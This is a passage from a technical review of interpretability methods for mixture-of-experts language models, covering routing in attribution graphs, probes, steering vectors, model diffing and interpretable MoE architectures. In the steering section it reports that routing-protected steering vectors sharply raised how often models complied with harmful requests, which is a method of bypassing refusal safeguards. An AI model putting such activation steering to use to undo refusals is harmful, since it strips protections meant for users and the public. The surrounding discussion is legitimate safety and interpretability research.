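The new method also helped find the replacements with the largest effects. For each of 24 questions, the researchers tried to pick the top five of 32 combinations. In Qwen, attribution patching found 54% of them, the five-step method 63% and the new method 79%. In Gemma, the figures were 63%, 78% and 83%, and the new method's gain over the five-step method was about as large as its standard error.

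The method is not yet a practical shortcut. For one question in Qwen, it took about 112 seconds to predict the effects of all 32 combinations, while running the changed model on all of them took about two seconds. The main results also used 32-bit numbers. In an earlier test with 16-bit numbers, a common format for running large models, its error was only 6% lower than the five-step method's in Qwen and 14% lower in Gemma.

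### How much fixed routing leaves out

The same study measured the effects of these combinations in the real models with both fixed and free routing. The five-step method was almost perfect with fixed routing, where its average error fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002 in Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 in Gemma. Under free routing, using 20 steps instead of five barely helped. Most of the error therefore came from later routers choosing different experts, which happened in 92% of the combinations in Qwen and 84% in Gemma.

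Xu and colleagues emphasise that fixed routing kept more than 90% of the average size of the effects, but the effects of individual combinations changed more. The effect with fixed routing differed from the effect with free routing by 0.058 on average in Qwen, where the average effect was 0.108, and by 0.123 in Gemma, where the average effect was 0.401. An explanation based on fixed routing could therefore be quite wrong about what a particular change does when the model runs normally.

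The new method closes only part of this gap. On the same combinations, its remaining error was 0.030 in Qwen and 0.072 in Gemma, a little over half the difference between fixed and free routing.

These interventions were fairly drastic, since each one forced the model to use an expert that the router had not selected. A smaller change might leave all later routing the same. But tests of attribution graphs often use large changes too. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of a feature's activation, which moves the residual stream twice as far as removing the feature. In a mixture of experts, this would make tokens more likely to switch experts, and a graph with frozen routing could fail the test even if it correctly described the original computation.

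Running each test with both fixed and free routing would separate these cases. If a graph's predictions hold with fixed routing but fail with free routing, the graph is probably right about what the experts did but doesn't fully explain why they were selected. The difference between the two results doesn't measure how much of the effect passes through the routers, though, because effects that pass through the routers and effects that don't can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

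### What a complete graph would need

A graph that explained routing would need edges from features to router logits. Two methods described in earlier sections could help supply them. One splits the logits into contributions from earlier layers, and the other estimates how much each feature adds to an expert's margin over competing experts.

The graph should also show the margin, because the importance of a contribution depends on it. In the four-expert layer, expert 2 beats expert 3 by 0.1. Suppose three features contribute +0.4, +0.2 and −0.5 to this margin. Removing either of the first two would make expert 3 run instead, although one contributes twice as much as the other. Removing the third, which is the largest in magnitude, would leave the same experts running. With a margin of 1.0, removing any one of these contributions would not change the choice.

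In models such as DeepSeek-V4 that use a selection bias for load balancing, the bias would also contribute to the margin. If an expert was selected only because of its bias, the graph should show this, since no feature of the text would explain the choice.

An ordinary feature in an attribution graph also has a threshold, below which it contributes nothing. When an expert drops out of the top k, however, another one starts to run, and nothing in a normal graph describes what that expert would do. A complete graph would need to store the outputs of the experts that came closest to being selected. In the example, it would record that expert 3 missed selection by 0.1 and that the layer's output would have been −0.063 if the two experts had swapped places. Xu and colleagues already record such outputs, along with derivatives that link each expert to later router logits, so their method provides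 much of what such a graph needs at the level of experts, but it doesn't connect this information to features.

Even then, adding up separate edges might not be enough. The researchers also measured the effect of each replacement separately in the real model and summed these effects to predict the combinations. The average error was 0.048 in Qwen and 0.091 in Gemma, larger than their own method's. One change can bring an expert close to the cutoff and another can push it over, so researchers would have to test some changes together.

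The number of decisions is another obstacle. A ten-token prompt in Qwen3-30B-A3B involves 480 router decisions. The graph could probably omit most of them, either because the margin is larger than any single feature's contribution or because the highest-scoring unselected expert would have produced a similar output. Researchers could test this by checking both conditions on a set of ordinary prompts and counting the decisions that meet neither.

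## Which other dense-model methods carry over, and how far up in scale?

Methods that only read the residual stream work on a mixture of experts without modification, and researchers have used them on models of up to about a trillion parameters. Methods that look inside experts or change the stream must account for routing. Most tests of those methods used models with fewer than 50 billion parameters.

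### Reading the residual stream

Every token has a residual stream vector at every layer, whichever experts ran, so researchers can train linear probes on these vectors the same way as in a dense model. Ye and colleagues trained such probes on six mixture-of-experts models with 7 to 106 billion parameters.

The logit lens also keeps its form. Because multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ is linear, the lens divides a layer's effect exactly among the experts that ran, apart from the model's final normalisation:

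$$W_U\,y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,W_U E_i(x)$$

In the four-expert layer from earlier sections, the output of 0.811 is the sum of 0.622 from expert 1 and 0.189 from expert 2. If a token has an unembedding weight of 2, the layer adds 1.62 to the token's score, and 1.24 of that comes from expert 1. *The Expert Strikes Back* used the lens this way to label experts.

Because of routing, a researcher can't tell from a reading of the stream alone which experts wrote the information. A probe in layer 20 may detect French equally well on two tokens even if different experts wrote that information to the stream. Some new architectures also complicate the procedure, such as DeepSeek-V4, which keeps four copies of the stream, so a researcher has to decide which copy or combination to read.

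### Probing inside an expert

An expert has activations only for the tokens it receives, so the average sample for a probe is proportional to $k/N$. Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896 experts per token. From a sample of 5,000 tokens, its average expert would receive 89, and holding out a quarter would leave 22 for testing. A dense layer would have 1,250 test tokens from the same sample. Matching that for the average expert would take a sample of 280,000 tokens, and experts that run rarely would need more.

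A researcher could use the full sample in two ways, but each changes what the probe measures. The first is to count the expert's activations as zero on tokens it didn't receive. The probe would then score each neuron as a detector for the whole model, as in the earlier example of the noun neuron with an F1 of 0.18. The second is to run the expert on every token, including those the router sent elsewhere. But the expert was never trained on most of those tokens, so the probe might describe behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

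### Steering vectors can change the experts

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest kind is the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, such as true and false answers. In a mixture of experts, adding the vector can also change the router logits and therefore which experts process the activations, whereas a dense model always uses the same feed-forward weights.

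The earlier router, with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), gives logits of 4 and 2 for the input (3, 1, 2). Adding the steering vector (0, −1, 2) to the input changes the logits to 3 and 4, so expert 2 now ranks first, even though the vector may have been meant for expert 1.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, prevent this by removing the part of the steering vector $u$ that the router can read. With the matrix $V$ from the earlier split into router-visible and router-blind parts, the new input is

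$$x' = x + (I - VV^\top)\,u$$

In the example, the projection leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0) and keeps the logits at 4 and 2, but it removes 90% of the vector's squared length. The loss is so large because the router's logits depend on two of the three dimensions. In gpt-oss-20b, a random direction would lose only about 1% of its squared length.

This is stricter than most routers require, because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the choice of experts nor the gate weights. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) therefore includes in the router's control signal only the directions that change the logits relative to each other. Removing only those directions from the steering vector above would leave (1, 0, 1), which raises both logits by 1 and keeps 40% of the squared length instead of 10%. Kimi K3's sigmoid router would still need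 the stricter projection.

The projection protects routing only at the layer where the researchers add the vector. Later layers transform the change, and some of it can then affect their routing. Zhang's team therefore first runs the model without steering and stores every router's input. In the steered run, at selected layers, they replace the part of the input that affects routing with the stored version. This requires an extra pass through the model, and it also changes the input to the selected experts.

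### Does protecting the routing help?

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on six models with 7.6 to 46.7 billion parameters. For truthfulness, they built the vectors from 200 questions and counted how often the model preferred the true answer on 200 others. For fact editing, they built a separate vector for each of 200 facts, then checked whether the model preferred the new answer and whether it kept the old answer to a related question.

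The table gives averages over the six models. Of the four kinds of vector, only RepE, an existing steering method, lacks routing protection. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the mean difference for variation within the two sets of examples, and the last method matches the pattern of variation in one set to that in the other.

| Steering vector | True answer preferred | New fact preferred | Related fact kept |
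|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| Mean difference, protected | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| Linear discriminant, protected | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
| Matched variation, protected | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

The truthfulness gains are fairly large, but much of the gain comes from the choice of vector. With the same routing protection, the best vector beat the mean-difference vector by 12 points. The comparison with RepE changes both the vector and the treatment of routing, so it can't separate their effects.

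The 96.3% success rate overstates how well the fact editing worked, because the edited models kept the old answer to only 22.9% of the related questions. A vector that promoted the new answer regardless of the question would score 100% on the edited facts and 0% on the related questions, and these results are closer to that than to a precise edit. This may be because the paired examples used to construct each vector differ only in the answer.

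The best evidence for protecting the routing comes from a third task, getting models to comply with harmful requests. The same vectors succeeded 14.6% of the time without protection and 53.3% with it, with gains in all six models. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 67.8% with the protected vectors, down from 77.8% without steering. In a separate test on Mixtral-8x7B, holding the routing at its original choices raised the average success rate of four existing steering methods from 9.5% to 51.8%. That test didn't use the projection, so it is further evidence that changed routing was the problem.

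The size of the gain is less certain. The team used the same steering strength with and without protection. They apparently chose it with protection on, since the tuning score of 58% is far above anything the unprotected vectors achieved. The unprotected vectors might have done better at a different strength. The team also turned on the projection and the later correction together, so their separate effects are unknown.

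DeepSeek-V2-Lite gained the most from protection of the six models, going from 13.5% to 77.5%. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that RepE does relatively well on this model because its shared experts run regardless of routing. If shared experts made steering less dependent on routing, protection should have helped little.

The team also measured how far steering moved Mixtral's router logits. The cosine distance from the original logits reached 0.119 without protection. With protection, it was below 0.00001 in 12 of the 16 layers shown. The second result mainly confirms that the code works, because the correction sets the logits to their original values by design. The number of tokens that changed experts without protection would be more informative.

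### Is routing about the topic or the response?

The case for protecting the routing depends on the assumption that a model can change its behaviour without changing which experts it uses. To support this, Zhang's team compared the routing of coding and translation requests with and without an instruction that makes the model refuse. The instruction hardly affected the routing of the request itself, with divergences of 0.01 for coding and 0.03 for translation, against 0.41 between the two tasks.

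These comparisons differ in more than topic. The versions with and without the instruction contain the same request, word for word, whereas the coding requests have almost nothing in common with the translation requests, which come from a Cherokee–English dataset. Routers that responded only to individual tokens would therefore produce the same pattern.

Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing responses instead of requests. In gpt-oss-20b, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request shared 7.9 of their eight most-used experts, while refusals of different requests shared 5.3. The gap was smaller in Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 7.2 against 6.7. Routing therefore seems to depend more on the topic than on whether the model refuses. However, expert use was totaled over each whole response, so two responses could share their most-used experts even if many individual tokens were routed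 differently.

Routing can still influence behaviour. Athmaram and colleagues steered by changing the router logits and leaving each expert's input unchanged, the reverse of Zhang's approach. They also cite work that links some safety-related behaviour to small sets of experts.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Researchers often compare a model before and after fine-tuning to find out what the training changed. For dense models, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this with a sparse approximation, which it uses to characterise how Qwen2.5-Math-7B differs from a version trained to reason at length. In a mixture of experts, fine-tuning can change the experts, the routing or both. For the same input $x$, with primes marking the fine-tuned version, the change in a layer's output is

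$$y' - y = \sum_i (g'_i - g_i)\,E_i(x) + \sum_i g'_i\,\bigl(E'_i(x) - E_i(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises expert 3's logit from 1.4 to 1.6 in the four-expert layer, so that it replaces expert 2, and changes expert 3's output from −2 to 0.5. The routing term is −1.015 and the expert term is +1.003, so the layer's output falls only from 0.811 to 0.799. Comparing outputs alone would miss both changes.

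The split also depends on the order of the two steps. If a researcher updates the experts first, the expert term is zero because expert 3 doesn't run under the old routing. The routing term is then the whole change of −0.012. A study that reports how much of a difference comes from routing should state which order it used or report the split for both orders.

In real models, routing and output can change by different amounts. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning substantially changed the original model's routing. The paper's own method, ExpertCondenser, hardly changed the routing but changed the layers' outputs more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Measuring only routing would have suggested that ExpertCondenser had the smaller effect.

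A layer's output can also change little when the router selects different experts. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) studied models made by merging the weights of other models. It gave a layer the same input and compared its outputs under the merged model's routing and a source model's routing. Across six settings, the average cosine similarity was 0.90 to 0.98. The experts added and the experts dropped had almost unrelated outputs, with average similarities below 0.1 even for the most similar pair.

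Much of this agreement comes from the experts that were not replaced. Suppose eight experts run with equal weights and produce perpendicular outputs of equal length. Replacing one with a ninth, whose output is the same length and perpendicular to the rest, still gives a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers controlled for this with random replacements that kept the same overlap and gate weights. The real routes scored 0.11 to 0.15 higher, so the router's replacements were not arbitrary. But some of that gap could be because random experts respond badly to tokens that the router would never send them.

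Counting how many experts changed between two versions of a model is therefore a poor substitute for comparing outputs. Separately trained models are even harder to compare, because an expert in one may have no counterpart in another.

Activation patching and circuit tracing depend on whether the routing is fixed, as the previous section explained. The table covers the other methods.

| Method | What changes in a mixture of experts | Main evidence |
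|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the stream | Nothing in the procedure | Ye and colleagues, six models up to 106B |
| Logit lens | Nothing in the procedure, and the result can be split by expert | *The Expert Strikes Back*, three models up to 30B |
| Probe inside an expert | Only routed tokens have activations | *The Expert Strikes Back*, six models up to 47B |
| Steering vector | The vector can change which experts run | Zhang and colleagues, six models up to 47B |
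| Comparison of two versions | Routing and experts can change separately | *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* and *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, measurements of change only |

### The models behind the evidence

The next table lists the main released models in this literature by size.

| Model | Total parameters | Routed experts per layer | Methods applied |
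|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7B | 64 | Neuron probes, expert labels, stream SAEs, tracking through training |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B | 64 | Alternative expert sets, forced paths, steering vectors |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | 32 | Stream SAEs, descriptions of routing, expert paths, steering vectors |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B | 128 | Per-expert dictionaries in one layer, neuron graphs |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 128 | Neuron probes, expert labels, patching of single experts, forced paths, steering vectors |
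| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 256 | Transcoders in one layer, a few neuron graphs |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7B | 8 | Neuron probes, patching of single experts, steering vectors |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 128 | Linear probes on the stream |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 256 | Routing comparisons, stream SAEs, feature steering |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | About 1T | 384 | Stream SAE, feature steering |

The entries for GLM-4.5-Air and larger models concern the residual stream or the router's choices. Only the entries for smaller models include expert labels, per-expert dictionaries or patching of single experts. Lasby and colleagues deleted experts from two models of 480 billion parameters or more, but they tested how well the models performed without those experts, not what the experts compute.

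For lack of GPU memory, *The Expert Strikes Back* left out DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek-R1 was trained from. The team expects its findings to hold there because the routing is similarly sparse, but DeepSeek-V3 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, or 3.1%, which is half the share in the sparsest model they tested. Scale can also change results, as in the word-sense experiments described earlier, where the effect of meaning on routing generally grew with model size.

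### Dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), who ran those word-sense experiments, also trained an SAE on DeepSeek-R1 in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*. They had the model work through a simulated laboratory task and recorded 200,000 activations at the input to layer 7's router. One SAE feature was active on words such as "Wait", "probably" and "attempt". The router sent these words mostly to the same few experts, and the team concluded that experts specialise in patterns of thought.

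The evidence for that is weak. Three of those experts, numbers 81, 89 and 138, also received words such as "reactor" and "microscope", so they may simply have been heavily used throughout this one task. The SAE was trained on about seven recorded activations for each of its 28,672 features. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activations, so it used each activation about 600 times. An SAE trained this way could memorise its data, so it would need testing on other text.

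Goodfire, an interpretability company, has worked at a larger scale. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. The announcement gives example features, including some for backtracking, and early steering results. According to *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics SAE has 28,672 features, with 128 active per token.

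Steering DeepSeek-R1 differed from steering other models in two ways. First, it failed at the start of the model's reasoning and worked only after a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Second, when Goodfire strengthened some features too much, the model returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. Goodfire hypothesises that reasoning training teaches a model to detect when its activations are confused and correct for this.

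Routing could also explain these effects, since strong steering could have sent tokens to experts that didn't respond to the steered feature. Goodfire says it hadn't seen the effects in non-reasoning models, but the earlier language models for which it lists SAEs are dense Llama models, so DeepSeek-R1 differs from them in architecture as well as training. Repeating the experiment with fixed routing would test whether routing is responsible.

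Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. The company recorded residual stream activations for 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines needed about six hours. Goodfire could steer the model's reasoning during generation with the SAE's features.

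The engineers recorded the stream just after the feed-forward block, where the eight GPUs have already combined their partial results. This was convenient, but by then the experts' outputs have been added together. To study them separately, researchers would have to record them before that step.

### What per-expert dictionaries would cost

Bistras and Johnson's NR-SAE gives each expert a bank of 512 features. DeepSeek-R1's stream has 7,168 dimensions. Assuming 58 mixture-of-experts layers with 256 routed experts each, the encoders and decoders would need

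$$2 \times 512 \times 7{,}168 \times 256 \times 58 \approx 109 \text{ billion parameters}$$

That is 16% of the model's size. For comparison, SAEs of Goodfire's size in all 58 layers would total 24 billion parameters.

Banks of 512 features may be too small, however. Each of DeepSeek-R1's experts has 2,048 neurons, so a bank would have one feature for every four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four features for every neuron in a transcoder. That ratio would require 1.7 trillion parameters, about 2.6 times as many as the model has.

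Collecting data for a short training run would take little time. Bistras and Johnson's banks received an average of 625,000 expert outputs each. DeepSeek-R1 would need 20 million tokens for that, which Goodfire's system could process in under half an hour on one machine if recording more data didn't slow it down. Giving each bank 100 million outputs would take 3.2 billion tokens. Storing the outputs of all eight experts selected for each token, at two bytes per number, would require about 370 terabytes per layer before compression, so researchers would probably have to train the banks while the model runs instead of saving the outputs first.

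Interpreting the results could be harder than training, because even the small banks would contain 7.6 million features. Labelling the model's 14,848 whole experts would be much more manageable, although that is about 13 times as many as the Hamburg team labelled across three models. The labels would still describe only each expert's strongest outputs.

### Closed models

The developers of leading closed models don't disclose their architectures. Anthropic's circuit tracing in Claude, for example, can't count as evidence about experts, because outsiders don't know whether Claude has any. If it does, the work would suggest that transcoders can work on models with routing at a large scale; otherwise, it belongs with the dense-model results.

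## Can a mixture-of-experts model be built to be easier to interpret?

Several designs make some part of a small mixture-of-experts model easier to interpret, but they usually lower its quality or require more computation. Four of the five covered here try to make neurons, experts or their outputs readable. The fifth, SA-MoE, makes part of each routing decision traceable but doesn't make the experts easier to interpret. The largest model any of the teams trained has 4.1 billion parameters.

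### MoE-X: fewer active neurons

A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide layer with most of its units inactive, but most units inside a running expert are still active. Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to reduce the number of active units in each running expert. Its experts use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and its router favours the experts that will have the fewest active units.

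Running every expert to count its active units would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the count. It treats the inputs to an expert's $D$ hidden units as draws from a normal distribution, whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it computes from the token's vector and the statistics of the expert's weights. The expected number of active units is

$$D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

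where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With 2,048 units, a ratio of −1.4 gives about 165 active units and a ratio of −1.0 gives about 325, so the router prefers the first expert. On its own, this rule would favour an expert that outputs nothing at all, and only the ordinary training loss prevents that. The score is also not a linear function of the token's vector, so the split into router-visible and router-blind parts no longer applies.

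The team tested MoE-X on chess, where the true state of the board is known. They trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in records of games, then tried to read the board from individual neurons. Coverage is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each property of the board, such as a white knight on f3, averaged across properties. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt using only neurons with a precision of at least 95%.

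| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Ordinary mixture, 2 of 8 experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| The same with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| MoE-X, trained from random weights | 0.398 | 0.657 |

Prediction loss was almost the same for the dense model, the ordinary mixture and MoE-X. ReLU accounts for most of the improvement in scores over the ordinary mixture. The special router cut the number of active units from about 313 to 166 but added only 0.01 to each score, and another training run might reverse that gain.

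MoE-X also had an advantage because it started from the weights of a trained dense model. Without them, its reconstruction score was slightly below that of a dense model trained for longer. MoE-X also had more chances to score well on coverage, which uses the best neuron for each property, because it had 16,384 candidate neurons and the dense model had 4,096.

MoE-X lost little quality on ordinary text. The small version, with 180 million active parameters, had a perplexity of 19.4 on one test set (lower is better), compared with 18.4 for an ordinary mixture and 22.8 for the dense GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The medium version scored 14.8, better than the 15.4 of its ordinary counterpart. To test interpretability, a language model described 1,000 neurons and then used the descriptions to judge which texts activated them. The small MoE-X about matched an SAE trained on GPT-2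 Small. The medium MoE-X did better than that SAE, but this apparently compares a medium model with a small one.

### Monet: 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, pursued specialisation by making experts extremely numerous. In one version, an expert combines one of 512 input matrices $U_i$ with one of 512 output matrices $V_j$. Leaving out the bias terms,

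$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts per layer, while the model stores only 512 matrices of each kind. By comparison, a million separate experts with one neuron each would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream.

Experts built this way are not independent. Each shares one of its halves with 1,022 others, and its gate weight is the product of its two halves' weights. If two input halves have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and two output halves have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the four experts they form have weights of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. The router can't use the first and last without also using the two between them. Monet runs several such routers in parallel, which loosens the restriction but doesn't remove it.

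Yang and colleagues suspect that this interdependence is why Monet, with a coverage of 0.312 and a reconstruction score of 0.528, scored below the dense model in their chess test. Unlike MoE-X, Monet may not have been initialized from trained dense weights, which could also explain its lower scores.

Monet also saves no computation over a dense model of the same size, though saving computation is the usual reason for using experts. To run efficiently on current hardware, it processes every token with all the halves and sets the unwanted weights to zero. It performed slightly worse than dense models, too. After 100 billion tokens of training, the better of its two versions averaged 45.3% on eight benchmarks at 850 million parameters, compared with 46.3% for a dense model with slightly fewer parameters. The equivalent averages were 47.8% and 48.4% at 1.4 billion parameters, and 51.1% and 52.0%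 at 4.1 billion.

To measure specialisation, the team deleted groups of experts. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other. Deleting a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject's MMLU questions by 2.7 points on average, and accuracy on other subjects mostly changed little. But Monet at 1.4 billion parameters answers only about 35% of these four-option questions correctly, so there was little knowledge to remove. Engineering accuracy changes in steps of 0.7 points, which implies about 145 questions, so the 4.1-point fall in engineering is about six answers. Deleting neurons from the dense baseline harmed other subjects more, but the team removed an average of 6% of its neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts.

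The programming results are more convincing. In a 1.4-billion-parameter version trained on code, the team deleted the experts for one language at a time and measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Across six languages, the share solved in the targeted language fell by between 9 points (JavaScript) and 31 points (Python), while the average fall in the other five never exceeded 1.8 points. In another test, deleting the 4.1% of experts most closely associated with toxic text lowered the probability of toxic output on provocative prompts from 93% to 77%, without changing average benchmark performance.

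These experiments are evidence that groups of experts specialise. The main evidence that single experts are monosemantic, the stronger claim in Monet's full name, is a set of examples. For instance, one expert responds to "Bay" in place names and another to the same letters in "Bayesian".

### Mixture of Wide Experts: one output coordinate each

In an ordinary mixture, every selected expert can write to every coordinate of the residual stream, so the experts' outputs overlap. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert its own coordinate. Expert 402, for example, reads all 768 coordinates, passes them through eight hidden units, and writes one number to coordinate 402. The router selects 38 of the 768 experts, and the layer adds nothing to the other 730 coordinates.

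This separation holds only within one layer. Expert 402 in the next layer writes to the same coordinate, and attention can write to any coordinate. The updates from individual layers may therefore be interpretable even if their sum in the residual stream isn't.

A toy task helps isolate the restriction's effect. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which the models had to infer to predict the output. Dense models, ordinary mixtures and restricted mixtures were equally accurate. In both kinds of mixture, the choice of experts carried about 3.0 of a possible 3.5 nats of information about the cause. But only the restricted mixtures concentrated the causes in a few output coordinates.

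The team then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code, with nearly the same computation per token. To score a coordinate, GPT-5.6 Luna described it from 20 passages where it was strongly active and rated how well the description fitted 20 more. If $r$ is that rating, from 0 to 1, and $q$ is the rating of a description borrowed from another coordinate, then

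$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

| Model | Parameters | Loss (nats) | Specificity of its own coordinates | After random rotation | With an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104M | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274M | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 0.556 |
| Ordinary mixture | 364M | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 | Not reported |

This is fairly good evidence that a model's own coordinates can be readable without a trained dictionary. The advantage disappears when the coordinates are rotated at random, so it comes from the coordinates themselves. The coordinates were about as specific as the features of an SAE trained on the dense model, but that SAE had 12,288 features per layer, 16 times the number of coordinates, so it could describe much finer distinctions.

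The ordinary mixture had the highest raw rating of the three, 0.630, but its specificity score was low because descriptions borrowed from other coordinates still scored 0.495. Its descriptions were mostly too vague to tell coordinates apart. This is weaker evidence that ordinary mixtures are hard to interpret than it seems, because researchers wouldn't normally look for interpretable features in their output coordinates. *The Expert Strikes Back* instead probed the neurons inside experts and found them easier to interpret than dense neurons. Applying the specificity score to the ordinary mixture's 6,144 expert neurons per layer would be a fairer test.

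The restricted mixture performed considerably worse than the ordinary one. At about the same computation per token, the ordinary mixture improved on the dense model by 0.232 nats and the restricted one by 0.035, only 15% as much. The ordinary mixture had a third more parameters, which may explain part of the gap. The restricted model ran at 98% of the dense model's speed.

Mankash's team also used the coordinates to trace and change predictions. For the prompt "A right angle is 90", they set four coordinates with labels about numbers and measurement to zero, which lowered the logit for "degrees" by 1.79. The word's probability fell only from 0.715 to 0.670. It would have fallen to about 0.30 if no other logit had changed, so the logits of competing words must have fallen by most of the same amount.

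Steering worked better. A detector using 15 coordinates flagged 99 of 100 requests about making explosives and 8 of 100 harmless ones. Adding seven stored values then made "not" the most likely word after "I am" in all 99 cases. Seven coordinates chosen the same way had no such effect in the dense model. Steering vectors normally use every coordinate, though, so this result doesn't show that dense models resist steering. The test stopped after one word, so it didn't show whether the model would go on to refuse.

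### Geometric Routing: experts with one neuron

Ternovtsii and Bilak compared routing schemes in models of about 80 million parameters, whose design also makes the experts easier to interpret. Each model has eight layers of 1,024 experts, each with one hidden unit. An expert can read only one direction of the residual stream and write only one, so the logit lens gives a single list of the words it promotes.

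The researchers inspected all 8,192 of these experts and found that about 15% clearly promoted words from one category, such as European capitals. About 65% were moderately polysemantic, 12% mostly handled very common tokens and fragments of formatting, and 8% turned one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into endings. These results contradict the researchers' description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction". A single direction can promote unrelated words, just as a single neuron can respond to them.

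Removing one expert sometimes changed a prediction a lot. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the model gave "brain" a probability of 15.6%, which fell to 3.9% without expert 420 in layer 6. The predictions with and without this expert diverged by 0.468 nats, the largest overall change in the knockout experiment. The average in that layer was 0.162 nats.

The knockout shows that the expert mattered for this prediction, but it is weak evidence that the expert has a medical function. The researchers chose it because it had the highest weight in its layer on this prompt, and they did not report removing the other experts that ran in that layer. In a separate experiment, they chose experts to block by label. Blocking one geographical expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%, while blocking random experts had no effect. But a random expert runs on only about 1% of tokens,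 so most random removals change nothing. Blocking two of the four labelled experts also had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts.

Rewriting an expert's output is more informative. Replacing the output direction of a geographical expert lowered the probability of place words by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change it on control prompts.

The router is also easier to inspect than a linear one, because it places tokens and experts in the same space, and experts with similar positions receive similar tokens. Steering also worked with the linear router, so control doesn't require this geometry. The linear router had slightly lower perplexity but more parameters. An expert's position shows which tokens it will receive, but not which earlier layers moved a particular token towards it.

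### SA-MoE: a record of routing influences

Javat and Kazakov (2026) addressed that gap in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*. Their design, SA-MoE, carries a separate vector of 128 numbers, called the state, from layer to layer. Every router takes both the state and the residual stream as input, but the experts don't receive the state. The state starts at zero, and each layer adds a learned update, called a write.

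If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights that connect the state to the logits of experts $a$ and $b$, the state's contribution to the margin between them is exactly

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot s = \sum_{\ell} (w_a - w_b)\cdot \Delta s_\ell$$

where $\Delta s_\ell$ is the write from layer $\ell$. Suppose the writes from layers 2, 5 and 9 contribute +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2, while the residual stream contributes −0.3. Expert $a$ wins by 0.2. The record explains the state's +0.5 layer by layer, but not the stream's −0.3. Nor would removing layer 2's write necessarily lower the margin by 0.4, because later layers might then write something different.

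The researchers converted dense models of 135 and 270 million parameters into mixtures of about 1.4 billion parameters, which run 2 of 16 routed experts and a shared one. They trained each version three times. Compared with ordinary mixtures, the state added less than 1% to the computation. It raised perplexity by 0.19% in the first model and lowered it by 0.06% in the second. Benchmark results met the researchers' preset limit for the first model and were inconclusive for the second.

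The routers clearly used the state, since removing its contribution at a single router changed the selected pair of experts in 88% of decisions in the first model and 70% in the second. A fixed bias, the same for every token, could also have this effect. But the state also predicted the top expert at later layers with 81% and 77% accuracy, so it contains information about individual tokens. A trained 128-dimensional summary of the ordinary stream predicted the top expert slightly better.

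The record identified the most important writes less reliably in the first model than in the second. Its rank correlation with the measured effects of removing writes was 0.37 in the first and 0.82 in the second, while multiplying each write by its gradient gave 0.77 and 0.89. The researchers also applied Li and colleagues' decomposition of router logits, described earlier, to their ordinary mixture-of-experts models. It gave correlations of 0.57 and 0.62, though for contributions from the stream instead of writes, so routing was partly traceable without a new architecture. Because the writes have no labels, one can tell from the record that layer 2 favoured an expert, but not that it did so because the text was about anatomy.

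### Scores on different scales

| Design | What it exposes | What the researchers scored | Does it trace routing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | Neurons | Detection of board properties, accuracy of descriptions | No, though the selection rule is explicit |
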